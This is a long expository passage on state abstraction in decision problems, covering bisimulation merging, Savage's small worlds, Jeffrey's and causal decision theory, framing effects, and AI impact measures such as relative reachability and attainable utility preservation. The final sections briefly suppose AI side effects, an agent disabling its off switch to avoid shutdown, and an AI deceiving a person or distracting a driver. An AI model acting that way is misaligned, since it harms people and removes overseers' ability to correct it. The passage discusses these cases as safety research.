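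These are worst cases, so Abel and colleagues also tested merging in five simulated tasks. They solved each task first, greedily merged states whose $Q^*$ values were within $\varepsilon$, gave merged states equal weights, and used $\gamma = 0.95$. In a ten-state chain, merging more states did not reduce the reward. In a randomly generated task with 100 states and three actions, no two states had identical values, so exact merging removed no states. Raising the tolerance in that task gradually reduced both the number of states and the reward.

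In the taxi task, by contrast, the agent lost nothing up to a tolerance of about 0.025, and beyond that the reward fell sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to the task having a goal, since the agent gets no reward once merging removes a distinction it needs to deliver the passenger. The bound also becomes empty at 0.025 for this discount rate, which may be a coincidence. Just below that point, the bound allowed a loss of almost the whole 20, but the real loss was zero.

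### When merging hides what the agent needs

The loss is largest when the merged states require different actions. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states, a and b, and two actions. Action A always leads to a, and action B always leads to b. The reward is 1 if the action changes the state and −1 if it doesn't. An agent that sees the state can get a reward of 1 at every step by choosing B in a and A in b.

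Now suppose that both states look the same to the agent. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its options are as follows.

| Policy | What the agent must know | Value from the better start | Value from the worse start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action in each state | The state | 10 | 10 |
| Always the same action | Nothing | −8 | −10 |
| Coin flip at every step | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A and B in turn | Its last action | 10 | 8 |

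An agent that always chooses A earns 1 at most once, by moving from b to a, and then −1 at every later step, so its score is at best 1 − 9 = −8. This is close to the worst possible score, −10. As Singh and colleagues stress, the loss can be arbitrarily large, but only if the rewards are made larger, which also widens the range of possible scores.

The two states have similar $Q^*$ values. In a, action B is worth 10 and action A is worth 8, and in b the values are swapped. The gap is only 2, but if the states are merged, an agent with a fixed action loses at least 18 because it repeats the mistake at every step.

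Solving the merged model doesn't reveal the problem. With equal weights on a and b, both actions have an average reward of 0, so every policy appears to have a value of 0. That value is correct for the coin flip, but always choosing the same action changes the weights. An agent that always chooses A is in a from the second step on, where the reward is −1 for A and would be 1 for B. A modeller who takes the weights from this behaviour will conclude that B is better. Once the agent switches to always choosing B, it stays in b, and the same calculation makes A look better.

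Every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. The agent in this example does better if it randomises or remembers, only because of how its states are divided. If it can't remember anything, flipping a coin is the best it can do from an unknown start. If it can remember its last action, it should do the opposite, because A always leads to state a and B to state b. A log of past actions was useless to the delivery robot, which could already see where it was, but here one entry of such a log is enough to identify the current state.

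Merging can also leave no single policy that is best from every state. In another example from Singh and colleagues, one starting point leads to a state where the agent should choose A, a second leads to a state where it should choose B, and the agent can't tell the two states apart. Making A more likely therefore helps from the first starting point but hurts from the second, so ranking policies requires deciding how much each starting point counts. Singh and colleagues recommend ranking them by average reward per step instead, and prove that this is equivalent to weighting the value of each observation by how often the agent makes it.

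Even with a ranking, finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard, a result that *Learning Policies with External Memory* credits to Littman. The same paper notes that memoryless policies still do fairly well in many partly observed tasks. The alternative is to reconstruct the hidden state from memory, which Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, describe as notoriously resource-intensive.

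### Abstractions that a program finds

So far, either a person has chosen which states to merge or a program has done so after solving the problem. Computing the bisimulation distance first does not save work. A single linear program finds the optimal values directly, whereas each round of the distance computation requires solving one transport problem for every action and every pair of states. For a taxi task with 500 states and six actions, that is about 750,000 transport problems per round. According to *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), the time to solve each one can grow slightly faster than the cube of the number of states.

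From about 2019, researchers trained neural networks to approximate the distance from samples of experience. Rosas lists several such methods, including DeepMDP, by Gelada and colleagues (2019), and MICo, by Castro and colleagues (2021). Such a network maps each observation, such as a camera image, to a list of numbers, and is trained to give similar numbers to observations with similar rewards and consequences. These methods often produce only a representation in which irrelevant differences are small, rather than a smaller MDP, so the exact guarantees don't automatically carry over. Papers from 2021 and 2023 addressed the weaknesses of the learned distances. More recent work returns to small models with known probabilities, where the loss can be calculated.

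In *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) define an abstract state as a probability distribution over ground states, instead of requiring it to be a block of them. They prove that the abstract model gives correct values for every policy if each next-state distribution $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$ is a linear combination of the distributions that define the abstract states. The model then needs as many abstract states as there are linearly independent next-state distributions.

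The opening example shows how much weaker this condition is. Every next-state distribution there is a mixture of "certainly Win" and "certainly Lose", so two abstract states are enough, whereas bisimulation needs all four. Win is worth 10 and Lose 0, and the probabilities for s and t give them values of exactly 4.5 and 4.59. States s and t remain separate, so the agent still sees which one it is in and can act differently in each. Unlike the merger of a and b, the method reduces the calculation of values without hiding anything from the agent.

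Zhao and colleagues tested the method on tasks with 100 states, including random models, a grid of four rooms and a pair of queues. With the full number of abstract states, their algorithm reached the optimum in every task. With 80, 50 or 20 per cent of that number, it oscillated and sometimes failed to reach the optimum. For such cases they derive a lower bound on a policy's true performance and adjust the policy and the abstraction together to raise that bound.

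They then compared this second algorithm with seven others on tasks of 3,600 to 6,400 states, using half the full number of abstract states. It reached good policies sooner in every task except the four rooms, where hardly any method beat ordinary policy iteration. In that task, the next-state distributions are all linearly independent, so the exact method needs as many abstract states as ground states. Part of the second algorithm's lead in the other tasks comes from its implementation, which uses fast matrix operations, while the other aggregation methods mostly use nested loops.

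Rosas allows some error from the outset and asks how much information about the state and action is worth keeping. The method assigns each state-action pair to abstract pairs with certain probabilities, and chooses these to minimise

$$I + \beta D.$$

Here $I$ is the information, in bits, that the abstract pair carries about the original one. $D$ is the average bisimulation distance between the original pair and the pair that represents it. A larger $\beta$ gives a finer abstraction. Engineers face the same trade-off when they compress a recording, and rate-distortion theory describes it.

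Rosas also proposes a rule for when to refine. If an agent is still learning within an abstraction, its estimated values can be wrong for two reasons, and the largest error is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,(\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}).$$

The learning error measures how much the estimates would still change if the agent updated them once more. The abstraction error is a bisimulation distance, and more practice with the same abstraction does not reduce it. The agent should therefore start with a coarse abstraction and switch to a finer one once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

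Rosas tried this on three small tasks, the four rooms, the taxi and DoorKey, with $\gamma = 0.95$. The first two differ from the versions above. In DoorKey, the agent must fetch a key to open a door on the way to its goal. The table shows the fraction of the original size left when the agent first had an optimal policy, next to the fractions for the exact methods.

| Task | State-action pairs | Bisimulation | Homomorphism | Adaptive method |
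|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 |

Exact bisimulation merged no states in any of the three tasks. Relabelling the actions helped a lot in the taxi and DoorKey but hardly at all in the four rooms, where most of the reduction came from tolerating error. The adaptive method's reductions also varied by task. It kept 37 per cent of the states and 86 per cent of the actions in the four rooms, while in the taxi it kept 66 per cent of the states but 24 per cent of the actions, because picking up and dropping off matter in few places.

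The comparison somewhat favors the adaptive method. Its fractions are effective sizes, calculated from the number of bits kept, so they give less weight to rarely used abstract pairs, whereas the bisimulation column is a plain count of classes. The experiments also began with exact probabilities and distances, so they show how far these tasks can be compressed, but not whether an agent would save effort by compressing them.

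In another test, a network administrator manages a ring of $N$ machines, each more likely to fail when its neighbours are down, which gives $2^N$ states. As $N$ rose from 2 to 7, the fraction of information needed to get 99 per cent of the best return fell. The abstract states mostly reflected local patterns of failure and the number of machines that were down, and an administrator would probably also check these first.

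The theoretical guarantee doesn't fully cover these runs because the error bound uses the worst abstraction error over all states, while the program used the average to decide when to refine. With all states weighted equally, the worst error can be as large as the average times the number of states, so the average could be low even if the abstraction represents a few states very badly.

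## Do theories of rational choice give the same advice however the world is divided?

Every merger so far began with a ground model with known rewards and probabilities. A person deciding whether to change jobs has no such model and must describe the problem from scratch. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) set out what became the standard way to do this. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. An outcome, which Savage calls a consequence, is anything that may happen to the person. An act assigns an outcome to each state.

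In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

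Savage states axioms for consistent preferences among acts. Someone who obeys them chooses as if maximising expected utility,

$$U(f) = \sum_s P(s)\, u(f(s)),$$

where $f(s)$ is the outcome of act $f$ in state $s$. The probabilities $P$ and utilities $u$ both come from the person's preferences.

The cook would need four states if it were also uncertain whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen can use two states, or can use $2^{12}$ = 4,096 states that describe all the eggs. In 2,048 of those, the brown egg is rotten. Savage holds that using the larger world does no harm in principle. But the largest world, the whole history of the universe, is too vague to use, and Savage calls it "utterly ridiculous" to choose a plan for one's entire life at once. People therefore isolate small worlds and decide within them. Savage could give no general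 rule for selecting these small worlds, and worried about what might go wrong.

### A small world with the wrong probabilities

In a small world, winning a convertible can be an outcome, but its value depends on the weather, the owner's health and much else that the small world leaves out. Savage therefore treats each small-world outcome as an uncertain act in the "grand world", the detailed model behind the small one. Each small-world state is a set of grand-world states. Savage calls a small world a microcosm if it satisfies all the axioms and its probabilities and utilities agree with those of the grand world. A pseudo-microcosm also satisfies the axioms, but its probabilities may differ from those of the grand world.

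Suppose a person thinks a sunny summer and a rainy one equally likely. A convertible is worth 3 to this person in a sunny summer and 1 in a rainy one, so on average it is worth 2. The small world contains only two outcomes, the convertible and nothing, which is worth 0. Its states record the weather and the position of a fair spinner that has no connection with the weather. (One of Savage's axioms requires states that can be split into events as improbable as one likes, and the spinner provides them.)

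A bet that wins the convertible if the summer is sunny is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So is a spinner ticket that wins it with probability 0.75, since 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The person is indifferent between the two, and an observer who infers probabilities from choices, as Savage's theory does, concludes that this person gives a sunny summer a probability of 0.75. The grand-world probability is 0.5. In general, if $h$ is the better of two outcomes and $g$ the worse, the small world gives an event $B$ the probability

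$$Q(B) = P(B)\,\frac{E(h - g \mid B)}{E(h - g)},$$

where $E$ is the expected value in the grand world. Events in which the prize matters more therefore look more probable than they are.

Within this small world, the error is harmless. Savage proves that a pseudo-microcosm always has the right utilities, and combining them with the distorted probabilities gives every bet its correct value. The error becomes harmful if the person corrects the probability but leaves the utility unchanged. If they multiply a meteorologist's accurate figure of 0.5 by the convertible's average value of 2, the sunny-summer bet seems to be worth 1. A spinner ticket with a 60 per cent chance of winning, worth 1.2, then looks better than the sunny-summer bet, which is really worth 1.5.

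The mismatch becomes clear when we add a cash prize worth 0.5 in any weather. With the convertible as the prize, the person prefers the sunny-summer bet to the 60 per cent ticket, by 1.5 to 1.2. With cash as the prize, the person prefers the ticket, by 0.3 to 0.25. This violates Savage's axiom that the choice of which event to bet on must not depend on the prize. No single probability for a sunny summer can reproduce both preferences, although both are correct in the grand world. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) argues more generally that Savage's axioms don't make maximising expected utility the best policy in small worlds.

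Savage showed that a pseudo-microcosm is a real microcosm if it includes two outcomes of different value, each worth the same in every grand-world state. But checking that an outcome has this property requires analyzing the grand world that the small one was supposed to replace. Savage thought the risk of being misled in practice was remote, at least for lotteries whose draws have nothing to do with the value of the prizes. He still called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution".

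### When the act affects the state

Savage also defends the sure-thing principle. A businessman who would buy a property whether the Republicans or the Democrats won the next election should buy it without waiting for the result. This is dominance reasoning, in which an act that is better in every state is better overall. It can fail if the act influences which state comes about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose passing is worth 8 units of utility more than failing, and the effort of studying subtracts 2. The student passes with probability 0.9 after studying and 0.3 otherwise. The exam is equally likely to be easy or hard, whatever the student does. Studying raises the chance of passing an easy exam from 0.5 to 1, and a hard one from 0.1 to 0.8.

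| Act | Pass | Fail | Easy exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 0 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Don't study | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2.8 |

The last two columns average over passing and failing. Dominance gives opposite advice about the same exam depending on how the states are divided. It recommends not studying if the states are "pass" and "fail", because not studying is better in both, but it recommends studying if they are "easy" and "hard", because studying is better in both of those.

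The pass-or-fail table misleads because studying changes the probability of passing. Savage's formula also misleads here, because it gives each state the same probability whichever act is chosen. Whatever those probabilities are, not studying comes out ahead by 2. If the probability of passing is instead 0.9 with studying and 0.3 without, studying is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and not studying is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. The easy-or-hard table gives the same two totals.

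### Jeffrey's formula and its proof

The agreement between those totals holds generally. In *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, and calculates the desirability of an act $A$ as

$$V(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\, V(A \wedge S_i),$$

where the $S_i$ are any propositions of which exactly one is true, and $A \wedge S_i$ means that $A$ and $S_i$ are both true. Cells that have probability 0 given $A$ drop out.

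The proof starts with the finest possibilities, written $\omega$, each of which settles everything the agent cares about. The desirability of any proposition $X$ is its average over them, $V(X) = \sum_\omega P(\omega \mid X)V(\omega)$. Applying this to each $A \wedge S_i$ gives

$$\sum_i P(S_i \mid A) \sum_{\omega \in A \wedge S_i} P(\omega \mid A \wedge S_i)\, V(\omega) = \sum_{\omega \in A} P(\omega \mid A)\, V(\omega) = V(A).$$

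The first equality holds because the two probabilities on the left multiply to $P(\omega \mid A)$, and each $\omega$ in $A$ belongs to exactly one cell $S_i$. The $S_i$ don't appear in the result, so every division gives the same answer.

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, holds that any theory of rational choice must give the same advice however the world is divided, a property he calls partition invariance. Savage's formula is sure to be correct only when the state and the act together determine everything the person cares about, and nobody faces decisions in that form. When a state leaves some of those things open, Jeffrey's formula averages over the remaining possibilities, with weights that can differ from act to act.

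Jeffrey's theory has a looseness of its own, however, which resembles Savage's problem with the convertible. Suppose one agent thinks sun and rain equally likely and values them at 1 and −1. Another gives sun a probability of 0.75 and values sun at 1 and rain at −3. Both value the overall prospect at 0. The mathematician Ethan Bolker showed that the two agents can rank every proposition identically, including all the finer ones. If the overall prospect is worth 0, then for suitable numbers $c$ the ranking stays the same when

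$$P_c(X) = P(X)\,(1 + cV(X)), \qquad V_c(X) = V(X)\,\frac{1 + c}{1 + cV(X)}.$$

The example has $c = 0.5$. Preferences alone therefore don't determine the agent's probabilities, unless desirabilities are unbounded. To fix this, Joyce imposes axioms directly on the agent's beliefs about which propositions are more probable. These yield a unique probability function, given suitable conditions linking those beliefs to preferences.

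### The division that causal decision theory needs

Jeffrey's formula treats an act as evidence, which many philosophers think is a mistake. Their standard case is Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever the agent chooses.

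By Jeffrey's formula, with money as utility, taking one box is worth \$900,000 and taking both is worth \$101,000. Causal decision theorists object that the choice can't change what is already in the box, and that taking both always adds \$1,000. David Lewis's version of the theory, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), uses

$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K)\, V(A \wedge K).$$

Each $K$ is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the available acts. The two hypotheses here are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. The weights $P(K)$ are the same for every act, as in Savage's formula, so the choice of division matters again. If the agent is at first equally likely to take one box or both, the same formula gives the following values.

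| States used in place of the $K$ | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Box full, box empty | \$500,000 | \$501,000 |
| Prediction right, prediction wrong | \$900,000 | \$101,000 |
| A single undivided state | \$900,000 | \$101,000 |

Whether the prediction is right depends partly on what the agent does, so it can't be a dependency hypothesis. In the last row, the modeller has merged too much, leaving only one cell. Lewis's formula then reduces to Jeffrey's $V(A)$, and the causal theory gives the advice it was meant to avoid. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* accordingly describes theories like Lewis's as relying on a "privileged partition".

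Joyce accepts the causal theory but wants to free it from this dependence. The idea is to replace $P(\cdot \mid A)$ in Jeffrey's formula with $P_A$, the agent's probabilities on the supposition that the agent does $A$. Calculating $P_A$ involves a method called imaging, which moves the probability of each possibility to the most similar possibilities in which $A$ is true. Merely supposing an act doesn't alter the past, so a box that was full remains full. For any division into events $E$, Joyce's formula is

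$$U(A) = \sum_E P_A(E)\, U(A \wedge E), \qquad U(A \wedge E) = \sum_\omega P_A(\omega \mid E)\, V(\omega).$$

The same proof of invariance works with $P_A$ in place of $P(\cdot \mid A)$. In Newcomb's problem, the box is full with probability 0.5 whether we suppose that the agent takes one box or both. If the agent takes both boxes, the prediction is wrong exactly when the box is full, so the right-or-wrong division gives 0.5 × \$1,001,000 + 0.5 × \$1,000 = \$501,000. If the agent takes one box, the prediction is right exactly when the box is full, which gives \$500,000. Both values match those under the full-or-empty division.

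Joyce's version makes the answer independent of which $E$ are used. It may still need a special division, though, because the causal judgements are now part of $P_A$. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* shows how to write Lewis's theory in the same form, with $P_A(X) = \sum_K P(K)P(X \mid A \wedge K)$. An agent who calculates $P_A$ this way must first identify the dependency hypotheses. Joyce's own imaging relies on judgements of similarity instead, and Joyce doubts that conditional probabilities without causal content could replace them. *Interventionist decision theory* keeps Lewis's division but takes its hypotheses from causal models, so that it too can apply to small worlds.

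### How people respond to different lists

These theories concern how people ought to choose, but in practice people's judgements of probability depend on how the possibilities are listed. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert put the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin at 2/3, by counting three cases: heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads. Splitting the first case by the result of the second toss gives four equally likely cases and the correct answer, 3/4.

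Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2010, build a theory of such choices. The decision maker gives each event $E$ a weight $\nu(E)$. Faced with a list $E_1, \dots, E_n$ that covers all the possibilities, the decision maker judges the probability of $E_i$ to be

$$\frac{\nu(E_i)}{\nu(E_1) + \dots + \nu(E_n)}$$

and then maximises expected utility. If the weight of every event equals the sum of the weights of its parts, the list makes no difference. Otherwise it can.

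Their example is health insurance that mentions either "surgery" or "laminotomy" (an operation on the spine) and "other surgeries". Suppose a consumer gives a weight of 4 to needing no surgery, and 1 each to surgery, laminotomy and other surgeries. Surgery then has a probability of 1/5 when listed as one item, and 2/6 when listed as two. Now take three plans, for a consumer who cares only about the expected payment:

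- Plan A pays \$3,000 for any surgery.
- Plan B pays \$3,000 for a laminotomy and \$2,900 for any other surgery.
- Plan C pays \$800 whatever happens.

If the consumer judges each plan by its own list, A is worth \$600 and B about \$983, although B never pays more than A and sometimes pays less. If the consumer reads both plans together, the finer list applies to both, as Ahn and Ergin assume, and A rises to \$1,000. This corrects the mistake but creates a cycle. The consumer prefers A to B, and B to C at \$983 against \$800, but prefers C to A because comparing those two plans mentions only surgery in general, which returns A to \$600. Igor Kopylov of UC Irvine identifies both patterns in general in his talk *Framing in Expected Utility and Ambiguity Models* (2015). Choices can violate the rule that more is better when beliefs depend on the description of one option, and can violate transitivity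 when beliefs depend on the pair being compared.

There is good experimental evidence for the underlying effect. Ahn and Ergin cite a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, in which car mechanics' estimates of why a car wouldn't start depended on whether the list of possible causes named a part's components. Forgetting can explain that result, but not one that Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2003. Their subjects knew all the days of the week, but their estimates of the chance that Sunday would be the hottest depended on whether they thought of the other days together or one by one. Familiarity seems to reduce the effect. Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that business students at Duke University were much less sensitive to how salary ranges were divided when judging their own programme's graduates than when judging Harvard Law School's. *Framing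 and Ambiguity* (Safonov, 2023) also lists experiments from 1997 to 2019 in which framing affected choices as well as stated probabilities.

### Where the finer values come from

Someone who follows Jeffrey's formula exactly can't fall into the insurance cycle. But to follow it, the consumer must already have a probability and a desirability for needing a laminotomy, and someone who has never heard of the operation has neither. The proof of invariance assumes that the agent has a value $V(\omega)$ for every finest possibility $\omega$. It guarantees that coarse values agree with the finer values the agent already has, but it doesn't determine what the finer values should be.

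Suppose the delivery robot values Off at 0.5, has never considered its log, and on learning of it judges the entries LL and LR equally likely. Jeffrey's formula then requires only that the values of the two logged versions of Off average 0.5. They could both be 0.5, or 1 and 0, or 100 and −99. All three pairs fit the old value, but the robot should care what it writes after shutting down only if the two values differ. The formula also doesn't determine how common each pattern of values is, which matters for claims about what most goals favour. An agent that replaces its model altogether may have no old value to divide.

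Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that people construct their probabilities and preferences, along with the small worlds in which they express them. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares the decision to a gambler's choice in a game of pure chance. The analogy is good for the spinner ticket, where the odds are given and the prize is worth the same wherever the spinner stops. It is weaker for a consumer who has just read the word "laminotomy" and must decide on the spot how likely the operation is and how much it matters.

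## Does the size of an agent's side effects depend on how its world is described?

The reward function of a robot cook would mention omelets, but probably not the vase on the kitchen shelf. If knocking the vase over saves a step, a robot that maximises this reward will knock it over. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but there are far too many such objects to list. They could instead penalise change in general, with what researchers call an impact measure. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent the reward

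$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward and $s'$ is a baseline state, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty is large enough to keep the agent from breaking the vase to save a step, but small enough that the agent will still break eggs to earn the reward for an omelet.

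An impact measure can only penalise changes that the model represents. Suppose a cooking agent can break a vase that affects neither its reward nor anything that leads to it. The coarsest bisimulation for that reward merges "vase intact" with "vase broken". The agent can still find the best way to cook using the merged model, but breaking the vase changes nothing in that model, so the penalty is zero.

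### Counting lost states

The simplest choice of $d$ is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But then any irreversible change earns the maximum penalty, so a robot that has broken one vase has nothing to lose by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, which averages the loss over all states:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big).$$

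$R(s; x)$ is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching $x$ from $s$. A discounted version gives less weight to states that take longer to reach. Because the formula divides by the number of states, the result depends on how the modeller counts them. Suppose the agent can break a vase but never mend it, and the baseline is the intact vase.

| How the model describes the vase | States | States lost by breaking it | Penalty |
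|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intact or broken | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Intact, or one of nine shard patterns that the agent can rearrange into each other | 10 | 1 | 1/10 |
| Intact, or one of nine shard patterns that the agent can't rearrange | 10 | 9 | 9/10 |

The last row assumes that the agent can choose the pattern by how it breaks the vase. If chance picks the pattern, each one had only a 1/9 probability before the vase broke, and the penalty is about 0.19. Whether the agent can rearrange shards is a fact about the agent, so the gap between the last two rows doesn't come only from the description. But merging the nine patterns makes the penalty 1/2 in both rows, and splitting them further pushes one penalty towards 0 and the other towards 1.

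Adding a log to the delivery robot's states can also change how its actions rank. The baseline is Start, from which the robot can reach every state. In the five-state model, shutting down makes every state except Off unreachable, a penalty of 4/5, while entering the room makes only Start and Off unreachable, a penalty of 2/5. In the seven-state model with the log, each action makes four states unreachable, so both penalties are 4/7. The two models are bisimilar for every reward that ignores the log, but relative reachability in effect gives each state its own reward, including states that differ only in their log.

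A coarser description can also change how the penalty grows as more is damaged. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases and four states, where the penalty for breaking one vase is 1/2. With more vases, each either intact or broken, the penalty for breaking $k$ of them is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The tenth broken vase then adds less than 0.001, so the penalty is almost the same for ten broken vases as for a hundred. If the model records only how many of a hundred vases are intact, it has 101 states, and the penalty for breaking $k$ vases is $k/101$, which is proportional to the number broken.

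Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, and counting a state as partly reachable if the agent can reach a similar one. For the vase, neither change is enough alone. If the intact vase has a weight of 1/2 and the nine fixed patterns share the rest, the penalty for breaking it is 17/18. If all ten states have equal weight but the patterns count as perfectly similar, the penalty is 1/10. Making both changes gives a penalty of 1/2, but only because the modeller has in effect merged the patterns by hand.

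Their experiments used small grid worlds and 10,000 training episodes per agent, and relative reachability fixed the fault it was designed to fix. An agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a box permanently into a corner, or more slowly by pushing it to one side. The simple measure failed with every baseline, while relative reachability led to the safer route. The baseline also mattered. When a conveyor belt carried sushi to a diner, an agent that used the starting state as its baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the diner eating it would also count as a change. The state included the boxes and dishes from the start, so these tests provide little evidence about how to choose states.

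### Twenty billion questions

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes an AI that maximises $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is its task and $R$ is the penalty for side effects. $R$ compares the future if the AI receives its start signal (event $X$) with the future if a fault blocks the signal. Full descriptions of the real world are too detailed for this comparison. Each one either includes the running AI or doesn't, so it has probability zero in one of the two cases. At that level of detail, even an AI that did nothing would make the two futures completely different.

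They therefore group worlds by the answers to an enormous number of questions, an approach they call "twenty billion questions". The variables might include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. Variables too closely tied to the AI have to stay out. Its own electricity consumption would give it away, but that of the whole county might not. If $V$ stands for a complete set of answers, one possible penalty is

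$$R = \max_V |P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \text{not } X)|.$$

Adding variables to this formula can shrink the penalty. Suppose the only variable is whether a certain factory will be running next year, which has probability 0.5 without the AI and 1 with it. $R$ is then 0.5. Now add the last three digits of a stock index, which the AI doesn't affect and which are equally likely to take any of 1,000 values. Each combination of values has probability 0.0005 without the AI, and either 0.001 or 0 with it, so $R$ drops to 0.0005. The AI has the same effect on the factory, but the penalty is a thousand times smaller.

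Armstrong and Levinstein allow for alternatives to the maximum. Half the sum of all the differences, for example, is 0.5 under both descriptions, and adding detail can never lower it. But if the designers refine the description until it includes the AI itself, this measure reaches its highest possible value, 1, whatever the AI does. The designers therefore have to stop refining before that point, and the formula doesn't determine where.

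The paper also proposes using goals instead of physical variables. This method checks whether learning that the AI was on would change the expected value of any utility function in a large set.

### Impact as a change in what someone can get

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) argues that people judge an event's impact by how much it changes their ability to get what they want. Scrambling stars that nobody will ever reach would vastly change the state of the world, but it wouldn't matter to anyone here. A \$20,000 bonus feels as important to someone who has no idea what anything is made of as to someone who does. The description of the world still has to be detailed enough to represent what the person cares about, but otherwise Turner thinks it makes no difference.

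In the comments on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Ricardo Meneghin objected that no agent works with the full state of the world anyway. He argued that a useful agent already has an internal representation that gives weight to what matters, so measuring change in that representation would provide a good impact measure with no extra work. This seems too optimistic, because the representation only has to include what matters for the agent's task. The robot cook's representation could leave out the vase.

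Issa Rice raised the practical difficulty that an AI measuring impact in Turner's sense would need to know a lot about human values and the terms in which people think, whereas a change of state seems easier to calculate. Matthew Barnett replied that rough knowledge might be enough, because a slight error in the goals used to measure impact needn't be as disastrous as an error in the goal the AI pursues.

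John Wentworth pointed out in a comment that people's goals concern variables in their own models of the world, which may not correspond to anything real. Someone who believes in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy. If an AI tries to preserve this person's ability to bring about what they would *believe* to be happy ghosts, it can do so by deceiving the person. If it tries to preserve their ability to make ghosts *actually* happy, it is unclear which actions would count. Turner agreed, and added that an AI might distract a driver who is about to notice a cliff, since noticing it would lower the driver's estimate of what they can attain. Turner concluded that the formal definitions weren't yet good enough to serve as an AI's objective.

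### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's practical method measures the agent's own abilities instead. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$ alongside its task reward $R$. Let $Q_i$ be $Q^*$ for the reward $R_i$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent receives

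$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent facing shutdown would gain ability by disabling its off switch.

The choice of states matters less when the set of auxiliary goals is fixed. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 per step while the vase is intact and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the penalty for breaking the vase is almost exactly $\lambda$, however many shard patterns the model contains. Adding such irrelevant detail, like adding the robot's log, doesn't change any $Q_i$.

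But someone has to choose the goals. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the number of states matters again. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the value of a position depends almost entirely on the best state where the agent can settle. The best of $n$ random rewards averages $n/(n+1)$, so with many such goals the vase example gives the following results.

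| How the model describes the vase | Best reward with the vase intact | Best reward after breaking it | Penalty divided by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Intact or broken | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Intact, or nine patterns that the agent can rearrange | 10/11 | 9/10 | 0.01 |
| Intact, or nine patterns that it can't rearrange | 10/11 | 1/2 | 0.45 |

The penalties follow the same order as under relative reachability because relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary reward function per state, each giving reward only in its own state.

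Writing the goals by hand leads to a similar problem, because goals can also be divided more or less finely. If one of thirty equally weighted goals concerns the vase, the penalty for breaking it is about $\lambda/30$. Listing the vase goal twice would nearly double that penalty. A larger $\lambda$ would also raise it, but would raise every other penalty too.

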